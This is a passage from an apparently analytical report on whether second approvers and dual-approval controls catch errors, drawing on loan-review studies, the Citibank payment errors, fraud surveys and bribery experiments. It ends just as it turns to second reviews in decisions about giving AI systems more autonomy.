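Telling people to check is not enough either. In Skitka's crew study, neither telling participants that they must verify the aid's advice nor reminding them on screen made a clear difference. Teaching them about the specific errors others make with such aids reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them notice events the aid missed.

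A signature identifies who did a check, but not how many errors that person missed. In the successful experiments, people expected feedback on their own performance, which the researchers could measure because every action went through a computer. A hospital or bank usually doesn't know which errors its checkers missed.

### Planting known errors

Planting errors is one way to test whether people check less carefully when someone else also checks. Airport X-ray systems insert false images of weapons and other threats into pictures of real bags, partly to counter the low-prevalence effect. The same images could show how many threats each screener misses.

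Cymek suggests using fake targets in other searches but did not test the idea, and these experiments support it only indirectly. Second inspectors searched at least as much of each image, and perhaps slightly more, once their partner began to miss targets, while the other groups searched less over time. The trainees who checked a report full of mistakes also stayed alert, but about a third of that report was wrong, far more than any organisation would want to plant.

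An organisation can test whether the second person is really examining the work by planting an error after the first check, so that it looks like something the first person missed. Planting it before the first check instead tests how well the two people catch errors together. Estimating one person's detection rate takes many planted errors. With 50 of them and a true rate of 70%, the margin of error is still about 13 percentage points.

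Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and checkers may learn to recognise them. A finance department can plant a false invoice fairly safely if the system blocks the payment. But planting a wrong syringe on a ward could kill a patient if the nurses miss it, so hospitals would have to use simulations.

### Whether loafing can make a second check worse than none

If only the second person checks less carefully, the pair will still find everything the first person found, unless the second person wrongly overrules a correct finding. The second check may still waste time. The first checker usually has to relax too for the pair to do worse than one person. First checkers did not relax in the image-search, chemical-checking or ultrasound experiments, but they seem to have done so in the nursing trial.

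Even when both people check less carefully, their detection rates have to drop a lot before the pair catches fewer errors than one person working alone. Suppose one person alone finds 70% of errors. If two people's misses are unrelated, each person's rate would have to fall below 45% before the pair did worse. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, each rate would have to fall below 58%.

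A 25% drop, like the one in the plant-monitoring experiments, would reduce the share of errors each person finds from 70% to 52.5%. The pair would then find 77% of errors if their misses were unrelated, but only 65% if the correlation between their misses were 0.5, which is less than the 70% one person would find alone. Loafing on this scale could therefore make a second check harmful, but only if the two people also tend to miss the same errors. Pairs did better than individuals in all the sequential experiments that compared them, and the simultaneous experiments found neither a clear gain nor clear harm.

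Each person may check less carefully as the number of checkers grows. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. For example, one person working alone might find 90% of errors, and each added person might lower everyone's individual rate by 13.5 percentage points (15% of 90%). If their misses are unrelated, two people together would find 94.5% of errors, three would find 94.9%, four would find 93.5% and five would find 89.3%, slightly fewer than one person working alone.

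## Whether a second approver improves bank lending

In lending, unlike when two nurses check a syringe, the proposer and the approver usually have opposed incentives. The proposer is a loan officer who benefits when the bank lends more, while the approver is a risk manager who gains nothing from an extra loan and takes the blame if it fails. This should make the approver look harder for problems, but it also gives the proposer a reason to hide them.

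### How a loan gets its second approval

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) describes how second approval works at a major European bank that lends to people buying a home to live in. A loan officer collects details of the applicants' income, living costs, debts and chosen property, and enters them into a computer. The computer calculates a credit rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the property's value. If both figures look safe, the loan officer can make an offer alone. If the rating is 9 or worse, the bank refuses. All other applications go to a risk manager, who usually accepts or refuses them within a day or two.

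The risk managers all work in one city and never speak to applicants. They read the same documents as the loan officer and ask questions by phone or email. Each loan officer always deals with the same risk manager, who can learn how far to trust that officer's impressions.

Some of the problems risk managers find are simple mistakes. In one case, the file counted the rent from an applicant's other flat twice, and the risk manager refused the loan after correcting the figure. Other cases take judgement. A couple aged 45 wanted to buy an old house but hadn't budgeted for repairs, and the risk manager turned them down. A younger couple with temporary jobs and no money to put in got their €500,000 loan after the risk manager asked for their CVs and saw that both had top grades from leading universities.

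The bank Berg studied paid its loan officers for volume and its risk managers a fixed salary. A bank could instead pay loan officers according to how many of their borrowers repay, but it would have to wait years to calculate their bonuses, and no employee can cover the loss on a failed mortgage. Most banks rely on a risk manager to challenge the loan officer's case for lending. At Berg's bank, people blamed risk management if too many loans failed. Risk managers also had an unwritten commitment to accept a certain share of applications, which was meant to keep them from refusing everything. They accepted about 80% during the study.

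### Why reviewed loans can look worse

At this bank, 3.18% of the reviewed loans defaulted within two years, compared with 2.81% of the loans that officers approved alone. The computer sent the riskier applications to the risk managers, so the higher default rate doesn't mean that review did harm. On average, the reviewed applicants asked to borrow 102% of the value of the property, compared with 71% for the others. Among borrowers with the same rating, reviewed loans defaulted less often.

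The same problem affects a study of 18,658 loan records from a regional Italian bank, covering 3,425 firms from 2010 to 2012. Firms were more likely to default when someone higher up in the bank had approved the loan. This may be because senior managers know less about a local firm than the branch that deals with it, or because branches refer their most doubtful cases to senior managers. The researchers controlled for the firm's rating and the size of the loan, but a branch manager may refer a loan because of a concern that the rating doesn't reflect. For headquarters managers and the general director, the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the year, perhaps because these people approved loans to the firms that the recession hit hardest. This is therefore only weak evidence that extra levels of approval make lending worse.

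### A threshold and a change of rule

Berg found a fairer comparison by using the rules that decided which applications went to review. The study covers 76,372 applications from February 2008 to September 2011, of which 8,512 needed a risk manager's approval. Until April 2009, only loans above 100% of the property's value needed this approval. In May 2009 the bank extended this requirement to applicants rated 6 to 8 who wanted to borrow 90% to 100% of the property's value, and to applicants rated 8 who wanted to borrow 72% to 90%.

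For loans of 90% to 100% of the value, the default rates before and after the change were:

| Rating | Before May 2009 | From May 2009 | Needed review from May 2009? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 5.26% | 3.42% | No |
| 5 | 9.36% | 4.36% | No |
| 6 | 14.15% | 2.54% | Yes |
| 7 | 17.44% | 3.46% | Yes |
| 8 | 15.97% | 4.84% | Yes |

One of Berg's two methods, difference-in-differences, compares how much the two groups changed. Default rates fell in every row, by about half for borrowers rated 5 and by more than four-fifths for borrowers rated 6. After allowing for the general improvement, the odds ratio for default across all the loans the new rule affected was 0.41, with a rough 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.61. Default rates had been about flat in both groups before May 2009, so the drop doesn't look like part of an earlier trend.

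The other method, regression discontinuity, compares loans just on either side of the threshold. Borrowers rated 6 are riskier than borrowers rated 5, and before the change they defaulted more often. Once risk managers reviewed their applications, they defaulted less often. Berg estimates an odds ratio of 0.34 at the threshold (roughly 0.15 to 0.79), which cuts the default rate by about 2.8 percentage points from 4.36%. The published version, *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg 2015, *Review of Financial Studies*), also reports that review reduced defaults by more than half.

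Loan officers could have biased both comparisons by changing an application's figures until a rating of 6 became a 5, which avoided review. If officers did this with their weakest applications, the unreviewed group would contain more bad loans, and review would look more effective than it was. Berg used a record of the figures officers first entered to correct for this at the threshold. In a version of the analysis that measures the effect in percentage points, the correction reduced the estimated cut from 3.3 points to 2.9. It also made the estimate less certain, with a rough interval from a cut of 6.2 points to a rise of 0.4.

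### What the refusals achieved and what they cost

Surprisingly, risk managers could halve the default rate while accepting four out of five applications. Suppose that five of every 100 applicants would default, which is roughly Berg's figure near the threshold. If a risk manager refuses 20 of the 100 and 2.5% of the other 80 default, the risk manager has accepted two of the five defaulters and refused the other three. The refusals therefore include 60% of the bad applications but only 18% of the good ones.

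That would be impressive for someone with the same file as the loan officer, so part of the improvement may come before the risk manager's review. In slides from May 2014, Berg compares the risk manager to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. The Church rarely rejected a candidate, because having a critic was enough to discipline the people who proposed them. Loan officers may likewise stop putting forward loans they can't defend. Only 28% of reviewed applications ended in a loan, compared with 43% of the others. Refusing a fifth would lower 43% to about 34%, so something else must account for the rest of the gap. Loan officers may have dropped weak cases, applicants may have gone to another bank, or the riskier applicants may have differed in some other way. Berg did not separate these possibilities.

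In the example, 17 of the 20 refused applicants would have avoided default for at least two years, but the bank still gains by refusing all 20. Berg puts the default rate among refused loans at 15%, as in the example, although a formula in the working paper implies 10%. The bank expected to recover about 69% of the money when a reviewed loan failed. At those rates, over two years it would have lost between 3% and 5% of what it lent to these applicants, which is more than its margin of about 2%.

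The balance between false approvals and false rejections would be different for safer loans. Among borrowers rated 1 or 2 who wanted to borrow 90% to 100% of the property's value, only 0.38% defaulted without review, so halving the rate would prevent about two defaults per 1,000 loans. Berg's result is strong evidence for reviewing borderline mortgages at one bank, which let its loan officers decide 89% of applications alone.

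Berg attributes the improvement to opposed incentives, because the loan officer and the risk manager had the same information. Review helped about as much with experienced loan officers as with inexperienced ones, which counts against the idea that risk managers were merely correcting beginners. But the comparison is too imprecise to rule out an effect about twice as large for one group as for the other. Risk managers may also judge risk better than even experienced loan officers, since they do little else. Nobody varied the risk managers' pay to see whether their decisions changed, so Berg's explanation is plausible but untested.

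### Swiss loan officers who inflated their ratings

Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about second approvers in small-business lending. They studied 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks gave to 3,661 firms between 2006 and 2013. As at Berg's bank, the loan officers had reasons to want more lending and the approvers, called credit officers, did not.

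All six banks used the same rating tool, which first scored a firm's accounts, age and repayment record. The loan officer then answered seven questions, on a scale from below average to above average, about matters such as the firm's management and the outlook for its industry. The tool combined these into a rating from 1 (most likely to default) to 8 (least likely), which the loan officer could override by filing a report with reasons. For 77% of the ratings, a credit officer then had to approve the result and could change it. Whether a rating needed approval depended on the loan officer's rank and how much the bank stood to lose, so loan officers knew in advance whether anyone would review their work.

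Loan officers answered "average" and overrode the tool about as often when their ratings needed approval as when they had the final word. This is evidence against social loafing, in which proposers contribute less because someone will review their work. But they used their judgement more generously when they needed approval, giving ratings 0.197 of a notch higher than comparable ratings that did not need it (interval 0.11 to 0.28). That is equivalent to adding a whole notch for one client in five.

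Credit officers reversed only about one in eight of the notches that loan officers had added. They reversed about one in six of the overrides, which are easy to spot, but almost none of the inflation that came through the seven questions.

Loan officers seem to have learned to shift their inflation from overrides to the seven questions. Brown and colleagues split the ratings by whether the loan officer had already completed more than 22 ratings, the median number per officer. Inflation was about 0.2 of a notch in both groups, but the experienced officers added 0.13 of a notch through the questions and 0.07 through overrides, compared with 0.05 and 0.16 for the others. Credit officers didn't correct habitual inflators more heavily than other loan officers, and loan officers didn't propose lower ratings after a correction.

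Brown and colleagues also had default data for two of the banks, which recorded 161 defaults after 3,889 ratings. Among firms with weak accounts whose ratings needed approval, each notch a loan officer added was associated with a default rate 5.5 percentage points lower. The loan officers evidently knew something that the accounts did not reveal. The credit officers' corrections, by contrast, didn't predict default. There were too few defaults to show that the corrections were worthless, since the interval for the weak firms runs about 3.4 points in either direction. But even the favourable end of that interval is smaller than the 5.5 points for loan officers.

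These figures may also understate how useful the corrections were. If a credit officer marks a firm down and the bank then lends it less or asks for more collateral, the firm may survive because of the correction, which would then look like a mistake.

The inflation is also open to doubt. Three of the banks required approval for at least 90% of ratings and two for almost none, so much of the evidence comes from comparing banks that may differ in other ways. Only one bank had many ratings that needed approval and many that didn't. At that bank, ratings that needed approval were 0.09 of a notch higher after adjusting for the loan officers' experience and gender, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.25.

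### How both findings can hold

In both studies, the proposer wanted loan volume and the approver did not, so opposed incentives alone can't explain why the results differ. The kind of information probably matters more. A mortgage file consists mainly of hard information, such as proof of income and a valuation. A risk manager in another city can verify these and, by looking carefully, see that the same rent appears twice. A judgement that a small firm's owner is an above-average manager is soft information, which is difficult to verify without knowing the owner. The Swiss credit officers had the incentive and the power to object but often lacked the information. Brown and colleagues point to the same difference between their study and Berg's.

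The two studies also measured different outcomes. Berg counted defaults, while Brown and colleagues tested whether corrections made ratings better at predicting default. An approver can reduce defaults without improving ratings, for example by insisting on smaller loans for firms with poor accounts. At the two Swiss banks with default records, 3.7% of the firms whose ratings needed approval defaulted, compared with 5.6% of the others. Ratings that needed approval generally involved larger firms, so this gap is poor evidence that approval works, but it doesn't contradict Berg's figures.

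Inflation may also do less damage than it seems to. If every loan officer adds a notch and every credit officer takes one off, the bank ends up with the ratings it would have had anyway. But ratings become distorted when loan officers inflate by different amounts. Suppose half of them add two notches and the approver, who can't tell which half, takes one off every rating. The honest officers' clients end up a notch too low and the other clients a notch too high, which gives the honest officers a reason to inflate too. Inflation had not distorted ratings this much at the Swiss banks, since the loan officers' upgrades predicted default about as well with review as without it. The officers probably inflated ratings mostly for clients who had some claim to a better one.

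### Committees that expected a score

If approvers sometimes fail because they don't try hard enough, a bank may be able to improve their work without changing their pay. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested this in a randomised trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small firms. A loan officer visits the firm and brings the application to a committee made up of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists. If they can't agree, they pass the case to a regional manager or send the loan officer back for more information. Unlike Berg's risk managers, the committee members all earn bonuses that depend on how much their branch lends and how well borrowers repay.

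These committees rarely refused anyone, turning down only 0.3% of applications when they decided without a credit score. Loan officers had already weeded out the weakest applicants, so the low refusal rate does not by itself show rubber-stamping. The committees also often changed the size of the loan. The average change was US$266, up or down, on requests that averaged about US$1,550.

The trial ran for four months in eight branches and covered 1,421 applications. For some, chosen at random, the committee decided without a score, as usual. For others, it saw a score at the start. For the rest, it had to reach a provisional decision first, knowing that the score would appear straight afterwards. The bank's computer calculated the score from information already in the file.

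Without a score, committees failed to decide 11% of cases. A score reduced this by 4.6 percentage points (interval 1.1 to 8.1). Members also spent about 45 seconds longer on each application, up from the usual 4.7 minutes, and the extra time went mostly to applications that already took the longest. When committees had to decide before seeing the score, about three-quarters of the improvement came before they saw it, though the exact share is uncertain.

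The members hadn't seen the score, so its value can't have influenced them, but they may have worked harder because they expected colleagues to compare their judgement with it. This would fit the monitoring experiments, in which people who expected individual feedback loafed less. Paravisini and Schoar also suggest that a score makes people bolder, because they can point to it later if the loan fails. That would explain why committees decided more cases, but it doesn't explain as easily why they spent longer on them.

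It is less clear whether the decisions were better. In the randomised comparison, defaults after a year were 1.6 percentage points lower with a score, but the interval runs from 5.5 points lower to 2.3 higher. This comparison may understate the benefit, because by the third month committees were deciding as many cases without a score as with one, perhaps having learned to estimate it. Paravisini and Schoar therefore also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones outside the trial. Defaults were 1.2 points lower in the trial branches, against a usual rate of about 9.5%, but this difference was only borderline significant.

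The trial did not assign any applications to a single approver instead of a committee, so it did not test whether the bank needs a committee. Its results only concern how to get more effort out of one.

### Loan officers who review an AI model's recommendations

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese lender where an AI model makes a proposal and a loan officer decides. The company relied on loan officers until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought people back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much it could charge risky borrowers to make up for losses.

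The model uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The company assigns each application to a loan officer at random. The officer sees the recommendation, meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and then makes the final decision.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The loans earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan, about 9% more than the 12,109 yuan the researchers estimate they would have earned on the AI's terms. But the officers' changes to those terms reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

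Much of the gain came from lending more. The officers' average credit line was 161,846 yuan, compared with the AI's recommended 126,947 yuan, and they also charged less interest and allowed more time to repay. Dividing average profit by average credit gives about 8.1% for the officers' decisions and 9.5% for the AI's. A lender with plenty of money would prefer the officers' decisions, but one short of funds might do better with the AI's.

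The estimate for the AI also depends on assumptions. Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers given a smaller credit line would have drawn the same share of it and defaulted equally often. For the 61% of loans in the sample that the AI had recommended refusing, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to other people at its average interest rate. They could not study refused applications, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping them.

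This arrangement is not quite a four-eyes control, because loan officers could overrule the AI's refusals, and the company told the researchers that officers rarely turned down an applicant the AI had accepted. One approval was therefore nearly always enough, as in what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy. The incentives were also the reverse of those at Berg's bank, since the more cautious AI made the proposal and the loan officers, who were under pressure to lend, made the final decision.

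That may have worked because wrongly approved loans cost the company little. It nearly always recovers at least the money it lent, if necessary by contacting the borrower's relatives or going to court, and borrowers can't escape their debts through personal bankruptcy. Letting staff overrule so many refusals could have a very different result at a lender that loses much of its money when a borrower defaults.

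The loan officers added the most profit when they learned something the AI didn't know. For example, their contribution was higher by about 0.5% of the amount borrowed when their notes mentioned that a borrower's family would help to repay. It was lower by about 1% when the officer and the borrower came from the same place, and by 0.7% when the officer had fallen behind colleagues in the number of approvals.

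The largest drop, about 1.5%, was for borrowers who also owed money to other lenders. Chen and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to follow a computer's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. But they did not measure the officers' attitudes, and an officer who values the AI's advice could still misjudge a complicated set of debts.

In July 2024 the company began to evaluate loan officers on the default rate of their recent loans as well as the number they approved, weighting the two equally. In the following six months, ties to a shared home town no longer clearly reduced the officers' contribution, and what they learned about family support became more valuable. But the losses grew when officers were behind their colleagues or dealing with borrowers who had other debts. Decisions during the busiest hours and around holidays also became clearly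 worse than the rest. The new evaluation may not explain all of these changes, because around the same time the company separated the loan officers' department from the one that brings in applications.

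## Whether dual approval stops payment mistakes and fraud

In August 2020, three people approved a payment in which Citibank sent out almost $900 million by mistake. A payment should be easier to check than a loan, because an invoice or contract usually settles how much to pay and to whom, and nobody has to predict whether a borrower will repay.

### How three people approved the Revlon payment

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. According to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2022), it wired them the interest plus about $894 million of its own money, the entire outstanding principal. Revlon did not have to repay the principal until 2023.

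Citibank sued to get the money back, and Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 trial ruling describes what each person did. Some lenders were moving their share of the loan into a new one. Staff processed this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, by entering the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that Flexcube then calculated the interest owed to each lender and routed the payments. Staff had to direct the principal to an internal "wash account" to keep it inside the bank.

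Citibank required a maker, a checker and an approver for this payment, and called this a six-eye procedure. The maker, who worked for the contractor Wipro in India, ticked a box labelled "principal" and entered the number of the wash account. The bank's manual required the same for two other boxes, "front" and "fund", but the maker left them empty. The checker, also at Wipro, reviewed the entry and saw nothing wrong. The approver, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, got an email saying that the principal was going to the wash account, and replied that it looked good.

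Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. The warning didn't give the amount. The checker expected the interest to leave the bank, so the warning seemed normal and they clicked "yes".

All three people believed that filling in the "principal" box was enough. The maker noticed the payment in a routine review the next day. Staff at first blamed the software, Flexcube, and the approver warned colleagues that the wash account setting wasn't working, but Flexcube had worked as its manual described.

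A shared false belief like this makes everyone miss the same error, so the second and third approvals added nothing. Independent checks would not have helped either, because a checker who re-entered the whole transaction from the original instructions would have left the same two boxes empty, and the two versions would have matched.

A better check would have been to compare the roughly $902 million about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million that was supposed to leave. Anyone could have seen that those numbers didn't match, even without understanding the boxes.

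Citibank recovered about $385 million from lenders, but ten asset managers kept roughly $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, partly because it would have been almost irrational for them to suspect that such a sophisticated bank had made so large a mistake. An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022 (East & Partners, *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal*, 2022). It held that the loan was not yet due and that the recipients had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked questions.

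### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The *Financial Times* first reported the error in February 2025, in Gandel and Franklin's article *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*.

A bank had blocked four small payments to a customer's account in Brazil because of possible sanctions violations. It soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in the system, so the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee should have deleted but didn't. A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, also missed the mistake. Ninety minutes after the payment posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the payment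 several hours later, and no money left the bank.

Anyone who noticed the amount could have caught this error without knowing an obscure rule about the software, because $81 trillion is nearly three-quarters of the world's annual economic output. The second official may have approved the payment by habit, or the awkward screen may have made the amount hard to read. Gandel and Franklin don't say which. In either case, an automatic limit could have blocked any payment that large without another person's review.

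The third employee found the error by looking at account balances instead of the entry screen. The Revlon mistake was also found in a review of completed payments. As in the Mayfield case, checking a different source of information exposed an error that a second look at the same material had missed. Neither check was a four-eyes control, because both happened after the payment had taken effect. That was early enough to correct the internal credit, but too late to stop the Revlon money from going to other companies.

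### What famous mistakes can't tell us

These two cases show how two or even three approvals can fail, but not how often they do, because newspapers rarely report that a checker noticed an extra zero and sent the payment back.

Even Citigroup's own count of near misses doesn't show what share of errors its checkers catch, because it leaves out the errors they stopped. According to an internal report that Gandel and Franklin saw, the bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 in 2023. A near miss is a case where the bank processed the wrong amount but could recover the money. With ten near misses in 2024, the checkers could have stopped 10 of 20 such errors, a detection rate of 50%, or 990 of 1,000, a rate of 99%.

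Former regulators and bank risk managers told the newspaper that near misses of this size were unusual at American banks. But banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no complete public data to compare them with. The fall from 13 to 10 is small enough to be chance.

### What fraud investigators report

There is much more data on fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisation they worked for, across 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and the typical fraud lasted a year before anyone detected it.

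Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audits and management reviews together exposed 28%. Document examination and account reconciliation, in which staff compare two sets of records, each exposed 5%. Tips exposed nearly three times as many frauds as any single formal check. The formal checks together exposed about as many as tips.

Payment approvers may still prevent some fraud. If an approver refuses to pay a false invoice, there may be no loss and no investigation, so the case is unlikely to appear in the survey. The survey mostly describes frauds that got past whatever approval the organisation required.

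The fraudster created false paper documents in 39% of the cases and altered real ones in 33%. Only 11% of the frauds involved no attempt at concealment. An approver who carefully compares a payment with a forged invoice will find that they match. Calling the supplier on a number from an independent source would be a better test.

Investigators also named the main weakness that allowed each fraud. They blamed a lack of controls in 33% of cases, someone overriding a control in 19% and a lack of management review in 18%. They blamed a lack of independent checks or audits in only 4%, but that probably understates the problem, since a missing second approval could also count as a lack of controls. The overrides matter because a second approver can't stop a fraud if a senior person can bypass the procedure.

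### Why controls and losses go together

ACFE compares losses at organisations with and without each of 18 controls. The list doesn't include dual approval or segregation of duties. The closest control on it is management review.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 |
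| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Job rotation or mandatory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 |

Losses are 55% lower in organisations with management review, but this doesn't show that the review caused the reduction. Losses are also 50% lower in organisations with a code of conduct, and a written code is unlikely to have halved them on its own. Organisations that have a code probably also have better managers and other controls.

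Organisation size explains little of this. Small organisations were much less likely than larger ones to have a code of conduct (57% compared with 95%), but their median loss, $126,000, was only slightly higher. The fraudster's position may matter more. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees, and an owner who is stealing can also choose not to have management reviews.

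The comparison can also make a good control look bad. Suppose a company would suffer five frauds, costing $10,000, $20,000, $50,000, $200,000 and $500,000, with a median of $50,000. A control that prevents the three smallest saves the company $80,000 but raises the median loss to $350,000.

ACFE also asked each investigator to describe only the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025, and it included only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible. Minor and unsolved frauds are therefore under-represented. Even when an investigator said that an organisation had a control, it may not have applied to the payment in question, or staff may not have carried it out properly.

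Tampering with cheques or other payments was involved in 18% of fraud cases at small organisations, compared with 8% at organisations with at least 100 employees. We would expect this difference if one person often both prepares and sends payments at small organisations, which may have too few people to separate those duties. But these are shares of reported cases, so they don't show how often this fraud happens at either kind of organisation.

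Research on listed companies also leaves cause and effect unclear. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, found that American companies with serious control weaknesses were more likely to have a fraud revealed later. The link came mainly from company-wide weaknesses. Weak controls may have given managers the opportunity to commit fraud, or managers who cared little about honest accounts may also have neglected the controls. Under either explanation, a finance department can't use this result to estimate how much fraud a second signature on each payment would prevent.

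A fairer test would resemble Berg's study of the rule change at the mortgage lender. If an organisation suddenly required a second approval for some payments but not for similar ones, researchers could compare how losses changed in the two groups.

### When several people collude

Requiring a second approval is supposed to force a fraudster to find an accomplice, but 49% of the frauds in the ACFE survey involved at least two people. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more.

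ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls together. That is plausible, but the median fraud lasted 12 months whether it involved one person, two people or a larger group, so groups stole faster but didn't evade detection for longer. Large schemes may also need more people. Two people who split $125,000 get $62,500 each, not much more than the typical lone fraudster takes.

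The high share of collusion could mean that controls work. Suppose that 80 lone employees and 20 pairs attempt fraud, and that a second approval stops 60 of the lone employees but none of the pairs. The control has then prevented 60 of the 100 frauds, but raised collusion's share of the successful ones from a fifth to half.

The accomplice is often outside the organisation. Vendors made up 29% of accomplices and customers 11%, while other employees made up 48%. When a real supplier sends an inflated invoice and pays a kickback to the employee who ordered the goods, the approver sees a genuine company and order with matching paperwork, so a second signature helps only if the approver knows what the goods should cost.

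### Officials who decide on bribes together

Laboratory experiments can show cause and effect because researchers decide who works alone and who works in a pair. Schikora ran a bribery game with 192 participants in Munich. One player, the briber, could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the offer, keep it and do nothing in return, or keep it and deliver a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and cost the public 24. The public's loss fell on either other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

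Participants played ten rounds with the same partners. Some officials decided alone, in groups of two (one briber and one official) or four (two of each). Others decided in pairs, in groups of three (one briber and two officials) or four (two of each). Officials who decided in pairs each received the full tripled bribe in the groups of three but split it in the groups of four.

The officials in a pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still couldn't agree, the honest choice won, so either official could veto the dishonest one.

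Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official, 47% with two who each got the full bribe, and 42% with two who split it. If two officials had each accepted 25% of deals independently, both would have accepted the same deal only about 6% of the time.

The veto failed because officials who objected at first often gave in. When each official got a full bribe, 73% of the cases that began in disagreement still ended in a corrupt deal, compared with 53% when they split the bribe. If every initial objection had stood, bribes would have succeeded about 24% and 22% of the time, respectively, close to the rate for officials working alone.

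But persuasion is only part of the explanation. About 40% of the first choices in pairs favoured the corrupt deal, well above the 25% success rate for single officials. Participants may have felt less responsible when someone else was deciding too, or they may have learned from earlier rounds that corruption paid.

Pairs were also better at teaching the briber to offer more, because they turned down small bribes more often than single officials did and rewarded large ones more reliably. In Schikora's model, the chance of a successful deal with a bribe of 10 units is about 72% for a single official and 90% or more for pairs. With a bribe of 2 units, the chance is about 15% for a single official and 7% to 9% for pairs.

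The messages suggest how corrupt officials persuaded their partners. Schikora sorted 132 statements from 22 pairs. In more than half, officials argued for a strategy to keep the bribes coming, such as returning the favour now or refusing it until the briber paid more. Only about 16 statements mentioned the harm to others. When someone raised it, a reply about future profits usually followed, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal. That figure comes from only a dozen or so exchanges, but it fits the way officials changed their choices.

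### Whether later experiments agree

Other experiments have mixed results, partly because they give the second person different roles. Verbel (2024) reports in *Easier Together* that a 2015 experiment by Frank and colleagues used groups of three as both bribers and officials. The groups offered more bribes than individuals and were more likely to accept them.

In Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's experiment, the pair acted as the briber, as when two company managers must both approve a suspicious consultancy fee, and bribes fell only when the game was repeated. Schikora found the opposite, but repetition alone can't explain the difference because Schikora's participants also played repeatedly. Who had to agree, how they communicated or what they stood to gain may explain it.

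Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two experiments in which the four-eyes rule increased corruption and one in which it reduced it. Three experiments with such different designs are weak evidence of what would happen in a real finance department.

Verbel tested whether sharing a decision makes corruption easier. Three players each started with 100 units. In one game, a citizen could offer an official a bribe, and if the official accepted, both ended up with 120 and a bystander was left with 60. In another, the official could produce the same result alone by embezzling. Officials were 9 percentage points more likely to accept an offered bribe than to embezzle.

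Verbel attributes this to shared responsibility, but an official may also accept a bribe to avoid disappointing the citizen who offered it. The citizen is also a partner in the deal rather than a second official whose job is to check it, so the result is only indirect evidence about four-eyes controls.

### What the games leave out

In Schikora's game, both officials automatically profited from a bribe. A payment approver normally gains nothing from a false invoice unless the fraudster offers a share, which is risky because the approver might report the offer. Honest officials in the game could refuse a deal but couldn't report anyone, whereas in the ACFE survey, employees' tips exposed more frauds than any formal check.

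The game also had no audits, and the only punishment was the fixed cost of delivering the favour. The same officials stayed together for all ten rounds, which gave them time to build a profitable relationship with the briber. An organisation can make such relationships harder to build by rotating approvers.

Dual approval could deter fraud through the risk of being reported, even if the approver never spots a false invoice. Suppose a clerk who steals $100,000 alone has a 10% chance of getting caught, which would cost the clerk the equivalent of $300,000. The expected gain is $60,000. If the clerk needs an approver who wants half the money, the expected gain falls to $15,000, even if the approver is certain to agree. If there is more than about a 5% chance that the approver will report the offer instead, the clerk can expect to lose.

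The same control is a much weaker deterrent to a larger theft. If the clerk could steal $1 million and the penalty stayed the same, the chance of being reported would have to exceed 58% to make the attempt unprofitable. If the approver is a close friend of the clerk, the chance is probably lower than that.

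## Second reviews in decisions about AI systems so far

Some decisions about an AI system's autonomy are small, such as when a developer changes a coding agent's settings so that it no longer needs permission for each command. An AI company makes a larger decision when it lets a new model write and run code internally with less human review, since that code may help to train the next model. Before releasing a model, the company also has to judge whether the model has reached a danger threshold in the company's safety policy.

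The developer needs nobody's agreement. For the other two decisions, the leading companies have written procedures that involve a second review.

### Users who approve an agent's requests

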